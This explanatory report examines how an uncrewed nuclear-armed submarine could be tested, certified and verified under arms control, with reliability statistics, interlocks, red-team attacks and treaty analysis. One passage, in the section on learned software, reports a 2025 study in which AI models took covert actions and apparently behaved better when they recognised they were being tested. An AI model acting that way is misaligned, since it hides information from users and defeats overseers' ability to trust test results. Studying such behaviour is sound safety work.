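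Most of the submarine's software would handle situations at sea, which are too varied to list. A simulator can run thousands of patrols a day, with storms, fishing nets and broken pumps, and it is the only safe way to rehearse a nuclear war. Engineers can check the simulator's model of the ocean by using it to predict the result of each sea trial. If the real submarine repeatedly drifts further off course than predicted, the model is wrong, perhaps in ways that also affect other results.

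The submarine would then go to sea with an instrumented dummy warhead. Early trials would take place on a range with support ships nearby, and later ones would be longer and further away. Engineers would block the submarine's sensors and cut its radio link, and the navy's own submarines would hunt it. Because it would have no crew, designers might tolerate more losses, as they did with DASH, unless the specification set a limit.

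Engineers would need to test both sides of the always-never dilemma. To check that the weapon never launches without a valid order, they would send the submarine garbled orders, expired orders and orders meant for another vessel, and confirm that it ignored them all. To check that it always launches when ordered, they would send a valid order on the last day of a patrol, after weeks of cold and pressure, and confirm that the missile left the tube.

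### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that the submarine has a probability R of completing a patrol without a dangerous failure. If patrols are independent of one another, the probability of n clean patrols in a row is R × R × R and so on, or Rⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if R were low, so it is evidence that R is high. To show a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the navy needs a run long enough that

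Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest number of clean trials that will do is therefore

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up to a whole number. For 95% confidence in 90% reliability, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.9), or 28.4, so the navy needs 29 clean patrols. The table gives the number for other reliabilities at the same confidence, and the time it would take four submarines that each made four patrols a year.

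| Reliability to be shown | Clean patrols needed | Time for four submarines |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | About 2 years |
| 99% | 299 | About 19 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 190 years |
| 99.9999% (one failure in a million) | About 3 million | About 187,000 years |

For high reliabilities, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A single failure raises that number, so if one patrol went wrong, the navy would need 46 patrols in all, with no other failure, to show 90% reliability.

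The same formula applies to Cold War nuclear tests. A typical American warhead design was tested fewer than ten times, and even ten tests without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the design was at least about 74% reliable. Designers had to rely mainly on their understanding of how the warhead worked.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real patrols. Twenty-nine summer voyages along one coast would be good evidence about summer voyages there, but much weaker evidence about winter voyages or other seas.

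### Why simple interlocks have to carry the safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the navy wants the chance of an unordered launch to be no more than one in a million per patrol, it cannot base its safety case on counting patrols without one. It can instead divide the job of preventing such a launch among simple interlocks, which are devices that block a launch until a particular condition is met, and test each one separately.

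Suppose an unordered launch requires two interlocks to fail together, and each fails once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. To support the one-in-a-thousand figure, engineers would need to test each interlock 2,995 times without a failure. They could run all of these tests, about 6,000, on a laboratory bench in weeks.

This calculation depends heavily on the interlocks failing independently. If a flooded compartment, or one error in a maintenance manual, had a one in 10,000 chance of disabling both, the total risk would be about 100 times the limit. The bench tests would not reveal this, because they examine each interlock alone. Designers therefore use a different mechanism for each interlock. One might need the code from shore, while the other might close only when it detects the acceleration of a missile that has left its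 tube.

With good interlocks, the navy could accept much less certainty that the rest of the submarine would work. If the navigation software failed on one patrol in a hundred, the navy might lose a submarine, but the warhead should not explode. The interlocks would not prevent a crisis if the submarine ran aground on a rival's coast. They could also make the weapon less likely to work when ordered, as the W47's safing device did.

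Rowan's *A Perfect Record* reports that no nuclear warhead has exploded by accident and nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, despite a number of accidents and close calls. This record supports using simple safety devices, but it comes from weapons with crews and guards, who may have prevented accidents that the devices alone would not have stopped.

### What learned software adds

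The submarine would probably use machine learning to identify ships by their sound, since nobody can write rules for every engine in every sea. Hruby and Miller cite Horowitz and colleagues, who think AI in nuclear systems will probably follow rules written by people because failure would be so disastrous. The navy could use such rules in the release computer, but using them in the sonar would be much harder.

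If the sonar software identifies 99% of vessels correctly in tests and detects 50 a day, it would make about 30 mistakes on a 60-day patrol. That would be tolerable if a mistake led only to an unnecessary turn, but not if it could lead to a launch. The 99% figure also holds only for conditions like those in the recordings used for training. Under ice, or in a wartime sea full of decoys, the software might do much worse without giving any sign of it.

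*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operation. Engineers could still add a check that measures how much a sound differs from the training data and makes the submarine move away from the source if the difference is too large. Such checks can fail too, but a false alarm from this one would do little harm.

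An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. Hruby and Miller describe changes to an image that people cannot see but that cause software to misclassify it. An enemy who recovered one submarine could study its sonar software and look for a sound that would make it classify a warship as a whale. The same sound might then work against every submarine of that type.

Another problem is that a large language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for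 o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

If a weapon's software behaved differently when it recognised a test, a long run of clean trials would be a poor guide to its behaviour on patrol. There is no public evidence that software capable of this steers a nuclear weapon, and software that only classifies sonar signals does not reason about its situation. Such a classifier could still perform differently on patrol if its test results depended on something found only at the test range, such as the noise of a support ship.

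### Attack by a hostile team

Accident-free trials would not show that the submarine could withstand an intelligent enemy. It could complete three million patrols without an accident and still launch its missile the first time someone sent it a well-forged order. The navy would therefore need a separate team to attack the submarine, with full access to its drawings and source code, because a real enemy might steal both. The team could replay an old launch order or plant malicious code through a maintenance computer. It could also send false satellite navigation signals when the submarine raised its antenna, or catch it in a net and try to open it.

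If the team finds no weaknesses, either the defences are strong or the team is not good at finding weaknesses. Engineers can help to tell which by secretly planting faults beforehand. Suppose they plant 20 and the team finds 15, along with six real faults that nobody knew about. If the team also found three quarters of the real faults, there are about eight in total and two are still hidden. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so two is probably a minimum.

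### Certification and retesting

People who did not build the submarine should judge the evidence, and they need the power to refuse certification. Strategic Air Command knew that the Snark missile was unreliable, but Air Force headquarters could overrule the command. Rowan explains that certification of American nuclear weapons relies on risk assessments against qualitative and quantitative criteria.

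Directive 3000.09 adds testing requirements for weapons with autonomous functions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour caused by interactions between parts of the system, and run repeated cyber tests. If the weapon uses AI, they must verify that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. The weapon's design and operating environment must also be monitored for changes that call for further tests.

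With some exceptions, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested after a waiver, but these officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were adequate.

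The directive sets no numerical limit like those for warheads. It calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission, and leaves work on minimum thresholds to officials. A navy that applied it to a nuclear-armed submarine would have to set its own limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and a numerical limit would address only a small part of that criticism.

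Certification applies to one version of the software. The directive requires checks that no later change has weakened critical safety features. Testers must examine each new operating state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new trial of the whole weapon. Updating a map of the seabed might need only a few checks, but retraining the sonar software can alter the response to almost any sound, so strictly the count of clean patrols would have to restart from zero.

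The navy could limit the retesting by keeping the release code on a separate computer, so that updates to other software cannot change it. The proof of that code would then remain valid. However, unchanged code can become dangerous in a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because its guidance unit used code from the slower Ariane 4. One number grew too large for the space the code reserved for it, and the backup unit failed in the same way because it ran the same program.

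### The Patriot failures of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows that a weapon can pass its tests and still fail in the field. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

A British inquiry published in 2004 found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because many different types exist. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they could not easily check with other units because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. Several protections that should have been independent were missing or weak at the same time.

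A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. Patriot therefore operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The task force also found that many earlier exercises had exposed the poor performance of the identification equipment, but that nobody had fixed it.

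Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate was lower than this, the Army would have needed about 61,000 sorties without such a loss, more than the coalition flew in the war. Many aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher, and fewer trials might have revealed it. Even so, the Army would have found it hard to detect such a rare error through repeated trials alone.

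Officers had already chosen the hypothetical submarine's target, so it would not have to identify one within a minute. Patriot is a closer comparison for a weapon that selects its own target, such as a torpedo sent to find a carrier group. Like Patriot, the torpedo would have to distinguish a few enemy targets from many other objects, but it would have no crew to question its identifications.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

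In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 staff to 46. Under Directive 3000.09, this office evaluates whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions. The armed services still have their own testers, but the cut halved the staff who check their work from outside. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly. The White House has also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which could change the testing rules. None of these steps dealt specifically with nuclear weapons.

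The nearest real counterpart to the invented submarine is Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed Royal Navy submarine that carries conventional weapons. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that it had communicated from Australia with the submerged vessel. On 13 September 2026 Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo off Scotland. According to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* (2026), officials had approved the project only seven months earlier. The vessel has no torpedo tubes, so engineers mounted the 3,700-pound weapon under its hull.

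Allison (2026), in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, reports that the navies used an exercise torpedo and that the trial focused on the connections between the weapon and the vessel. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* describes a three-week experiment for which engineers fitted Excalibur with a special system to fire and control the torpedo. The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026) states that the torpedo was fired remotely, and that it is unclear how the vessel and its control centre exchange information. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how an armed Excalibur would behave if nobody was in contact with it.

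One success is also weak statistical evidence, because the formula then gives 95% confidence only that the reliability is above 5%. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) reports that the next phase will use a different vessel and deal with command and control and with tactics. Those subjects matter more for nuclear surety than whether a torpedo launches.

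Seven months is thus a poor guide to how long it would take to certify a nuclear-armed submarine, though it does show that engineers can quickly attach a weapon to an uncrewed vessel. If a navy wanted a nuclear version, the vessel might be able to fire years before the navy had good evidence that it would not fire by mistake. Neither Britain nor the United States has announced a plan to build one.

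The US Air Force has avoided much of this problem with its new B-21 bomber by planning to keep people on board for nuclear missions. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for those missions. In August 2025 General Thomas Bussiere, who then held the same post, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer. Keeping people on board goes further than the official American pledge of human control over nuclear use.

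Testing is still necessary with a crew on board, since the Patriot crews also had the final decision. But with a crew, the Air Force does not have to show that software alone can keep a nuclear weapon under control for a whole mission. Keeping a crew is only a preference of the service's commanders, so a later commander could abandon it without new evidence that the software was ready.

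## How states could check each other's weapons

A navy could test its own uncrewed submarine for years and still give a rival little reason to trust it, because the rival would see only the hull, the dockyard and an occasional trial. Treaty verification must rely on such outside evidence. No treaty limits autonomy in nuclear weapons, but analysts have proposed at least three rules, which differ greatly in what an inspector could observe.

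### Three proposed rules

Hruby and Miller would ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is proven, and suggest that the agreement could allow some semi-autonomous functions as people come to understand them better. They do not say who would decide when the technology is proven. The obvious evidence is the owner's test results, which the owner would want to keep secret. Hruby and Miller want the United States to publish its research on fail-safe methods where security permits, and to consider joint research with other countries. This work could help governments agree on what good testing involves, but it would not show that a particular weapon had passed such tests.

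Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy experts, have proposed a narrower rule. As Hruby and Miller describe it, states would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. A drone that chose its own target would be legal if its owner could recall it. The words "fully autonomous" matter because nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, so a rule based on recall alone would ban most of the missiles on which deterrence now depends.

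The third rule would ban deploying nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems, whether software or a distant pilot steers them. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States and China agree to such a ban.

"Uncrewed system" is hard to define because every missile flies without a crew. A rule that covered only launch platforms would exempt delivery vehicles such as Poseidon. States could instead limit endurance, for example to eight hours of uncrewed travel after release. Ballistic missiles and most existing nuclear cruise missiles would fall below that limit, while Poseidon and Burevestnik would exceed it.

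The table applies the three rules to three weapons.

| Rule | Remotely piloted drone with a nuclear bomb | Nuclear drone that chooses its target but can be recalled | Poseidon aimed at a port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed systems | Banned | Banned | Depends on the definition |

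Hruby and Miller think their ban is, for now, "likely more verifiable" than the recall rule, but they do not explain why. The recall rule may be easier to verify, because inspectors can watch an owner order a drone home, whereas no demonstration can prove that a drone is unable to choose a target.

However, a demonstration shows only what one drone did on one day. American ballistic missiles on test flights carry a receiver that lets safety officers destroy them if they go off course, but missiles on alert do not. A state could likewise show inspectors a working recall link and leave it out of the weapons it deploys. The state would also hesitate to let a rival study a link that the rival might later jam or imitate.

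The third rule is the easiest to check because people and warheads are physical objects, but some cases would still be difficult. The B-21 bomber is meant to be able to fly without a crew, so an inspector who found seats in the cockpit would learn only that it could carry people. Inspectors would have to focus on the weapons, and the American B-1B bomber offers a precedent. After the B-1B lost its nuclear role, the Air Force removed the cable connectors used to arm nuclear weapons and altered the attachment points for nuclear cruise missiles. Russian inspectors could examine the result. Engineers could modify an uncrewed bomber in the same way, and reversing the work would take time.

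### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have usually relied on things they can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. Inspectors can't check software this way because it gives off nothing comparable.

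A state would be reluctant to show inspectors its weapon's code, since a rival could search it for weaknesses. If the weapon used machine learning, even full access might not be enough to verify it. Fujimoto and Benz report that methods for working out what a neural network does are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

The owner could also change the software just before the inspectors arrived or after they left. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in 2026, inspectors had to give at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country. That was too little time to rebuild a missile but would be plenty of time to load a different program.

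Inspections are much less effective if a state can undo a violation before inspectors arrive. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10 of the 50 missiles at a base and cannot remove them between the announcement and the visit. Inspectors who open one missile at random have a 20% chance of finding a violation, and after ten visits they have about an 89% chance of having found at least one. Now suppose the state instead installs a forbidden program in 10 of 50 torpedoes. If technicians can restore the permitted program within 32 hours, inspectors will find nothing, however many visits they make.

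A digital fingerprint could help a little. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. Inspectors could record the string on one visit and compare it on the next without reading the code. A match would show that the two files were the same, but not what the program does or whether the weapon runs the file the inspectors were given. Legitimate updates would also change the string, so the strings would never match for a navy that retrained its sonar software every month.

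States can't reliably tell whether a weapon is autonomous by watching it in use either. CNAS points out that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so autonomous weapons are likely to be essentially indistinguishable from remotely piloted ones. A drone's flight looks the same whether a person or software is steering it. Radio traffic offers a clue, since a remote pilot needs a link, but an autonomous drone could transmit meaningless signals to imitate one. A drone with both modes could also fly under human control for years and switch to autonomous control on the first day of a war.

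### What partial measures would show

Counting carriers sets an upper limit on how many weapons a state could use at once. Poseidon suits this method because it needs very large submarines, which satellites can photograph in port. If Belgorod and Khabarovsk each carry six torpedoes, the two submarines can take no more than 12 to sea. The count would miss any torpedo launched from the seabed, and it could not be used to check software or reliability. The method would work much less well for Haeil, which North Korea says it can launch from any coast.

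In an exhibition, the owner shows a weapon to the other side's inspectors and lets them measure it. Russia did this in November 2019 with Avangard, a manoeuvring glider that carries a nuclear warhead and is launched on a ballistic missile. An exhibition of Poseidon could establish its length and diameter, which are only estimated now. Inspectors might also see whether it had an antenna, and so whether it could receive a recall order, but they could not tell whether its software would act on one.

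Test notifications warn of a launch, usually giving the date and the launch and impact areas. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. The agreement does not depend on New START, but it does not cover cruise missiles or torpedoes. Extending it to Burevestnik would tell neighbours when a nuclear-powered missile was about to fly near them and make it less likely that anyone would mistake a test for an attack. A notice helps only if it reaches the people monitoring for launches. Norway had announced the 1995 research rocket that alarmed Russia, but the message did not reach the radar operators.

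Over several years, notices would also let a rival count the flights, which would give some evidence of how thoroughly the owner had tested the weapon. They would not reveal the results, and they would miss simulated tests, which leave no trace for foreign instruments to detect, however many a navy runs. Governments can disagree even about tests that do leave physical traces. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting secret low-yield nuclear tests, which China denies, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

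Telemetry is the data, such as acceleration, that a missile transmits during a test. Exchanging it would reveal more about whether a weapon works than any of the other verification measures. If the recordings included the orders the weapon received, they could also show whether a turn followed a command or came from the onboard software. Poseidon could not transmit from deep water, so Russia would have to recover a recorder and share its contents.

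New START provided for exchanging telemetry on up to five ballistic missile launches a year, and the launching country chose which ones to share. Under a similar rule, if five of ten tests succeeded, a state could share only those five and make the weapon look perfect. Notifying the rival of every test would partly correct this, because the rival would know there had been ten. A state with a faulty weapon would have little reason to accept both measures, since together they would expose the fault.

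In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after an attack. When an operator authorised an attack, the weapon system would record the order and the information the operator had seen. It would compute a hash of the record and send only the hash to an international body. If another state later questioned the attack, the owner would hand over the record. The body would recalculate the hash, and a match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the attack.

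Sealed records would not reveal that an order was already false when the system recorded it, or whether an officer had considered a decision or simply approved whatever the machine suggested. A worse limitation for nuclear weapons is that the dispute would follow a nuclear explosion, and the victim might not wait for the records to be opened. The records would be more useful for accidents on patrol. If an uncrewed bomber crossed a border after losing its radio link, its owner could open the record to support its claim that nobody had ordered the flight.

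States could also regulate what a craft does instead of how it decides. CNAS proposes standard signals, zones that armed uncrewed systems may not enter, and a way to show that an owner has lost control of a craft. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already use a similar signal, two red lights one above the other, so that others keep clear.

A state could use radar to monitor an exclusion zone in the air without access to its rival's software. An underwater zone would be much harder to monitor but valuable, because a torpedo kept far from the coast would need a long crossing to reach it. Such rules don't stop a state that wants to break them. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea made collisions rarer and less serious, but CNAS notes that Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

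### New START and new kinds of weapon

New START entered into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. It defined a heavy bomber by its range and the weapons it could carry, so an uncrewed bomber could apparently have counted as one.

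Poseidon and Burevestnik fitted none of these categories, since one is a torpedo and the other a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty had a clause for such cases, which let a country that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met to discuss the treaty. The clause did not ban such weapons, count them or give either country the right to inspect them, and neither country could impose a decision on the other.

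Russia accepted that New START covered Avangard and the Sarmat missile, because both involved ballistic missiles, but argued that it did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik. The United States could therefore use the treaty's forum to ask about those two weapons, but it could not require Russia to answer.

Much of New START had stopped working before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The expiry ended those limits, the treaty's procedure for discussing new kinds of weapon, and the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other national means of monitoring. American satellites can still photograph the submarine Belgorod in port, but the treaty no longer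 restricts how Russia can hide it.

An analysis reprinted by Iran Daily predicts that both countries will deploy more warheads than the treaty allowed. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the Trump administration promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control after the expiry but has not engaged constructively with Russia or China. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such agreements. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that the old treaty-based approach can work among three nuclear "peers". It says there is more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on many other nuclear questions.

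### What the pledges of human control cover

Government agreements on AI and nuclear weapons have so far been mainly promises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan, but lists none by Israel or North Korea. The wording varies, and the differences matter for a weapon that selects its own target after a president orders it into action.

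| Statement | Wording | Would it forbid such a weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Arguably, if choosing a target is part of executing the decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
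| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Unclear |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Possibly |
| Russian report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| US report to the same review | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Arguably |

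The best-known statement, by Biden and Xi, is also one of the narrowest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, describes it as a non-binding consensus about authorising and carrying out launches. The defence act has more force inside the United States because Congress passed it, and it covers carrying out the decision as well as making it. But releasing an autonomous torpedo is a positive human action, so the act could permit the torpedo to carry out the rest of the attack on its own.

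The phrase "in the loop" could make the American promise stricter. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a person must select and authorise specific targets. The government has not clearly said that this definition applies to nuclear weapons, but if it does, a weapon that chose its own target would break the promise.

A British promise of June 2022 goes further still, saying that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Under a literal reading, Britain would break this promise a few minutes after launching any nuclear missile, because nobody can recall one, so the government presumably meant something looser. Most of the pledges are ambiguous in the same way. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that governments may understand "human control"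 differently, from approving each action to merely being able to intervene.

None of the quoted passages mentions testing, and Russia has opposed some of the language that might bring it into an agreement. In its December 2024 comments to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint but objected to using terms such as "predictability" and "reliability" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is legally reasonable, but it also avoids a commitment that would be awkward for Russia because it owns Poseidon.

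In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states, and this one did not directly address weapons that navigate or choose targets for themselves.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty review of spring 2026 produced national reports but no agreed outcome. According to Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, it was the third review in a row to fail, ostensibly because of a dispute over wording about Iran. Earlier attempts to address nuclear weapons in agreements on military AI had mixed results. Shanahan reports that a draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. A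 document from a 2024 summit in South Korea does call for such control. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed it, but SIPRI records that China and India stayed out of both initiatives.

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. China's says that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account mentions a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Neither account, as War on the Rocks quotes them, mentions delivery vehicles or weapons tests, and the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. The channel could still be useful if a nuclear-armed drone went astray, provided both governments counted this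 as an AI incident.

Before the summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he wanted to stop the two countries from using the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. A shared definition would let one government say how the other had broken the promise, but it would not make the promise verifiable.

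### How much checking would be enough

Arms controllers usually accept verification that falls short of certainty. The American negotiator Paul Nitze argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By this standard, a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons might need less checking than a limit on warheads, because a few hidden torpedoes that chose their own targets would hardly let their owner disarm a rival, and the owner would share the risk of an accident.

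But Nitze's standard assumes the danger is that one state secretly gains a large advantage. An untested weapon is dangerous because it could make an error, and one weapon is enough for that. A treaty whose inspections reliably detected fifty forbidden torpedoes but missed two would leave much of the problem in place.

Agreement also depends on what each country would have to give up. Williams, who co-wrote the recall proposal, argues that states have repeatedly got rid of weapons they no longer needed but almost never those they still valued. The United States already plans to keep crews on its nuclear bombers, and China has announced no uncrewed nuclear weapon, so a ban between the two might not require either to give up much. Such a ban would not restrict Russia, which has spent years developing Poseidon and Burevestnik.

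Governments could start with testing. Su and colleagues recommend clear principles on safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards and oversight. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks, with independent audits. A government could, for example, state how many sea trials it requires before it arms an uncrewed vessel, without publishing the results. Rivals could then compare that number with the number of trials their satellites and sonar had detected.
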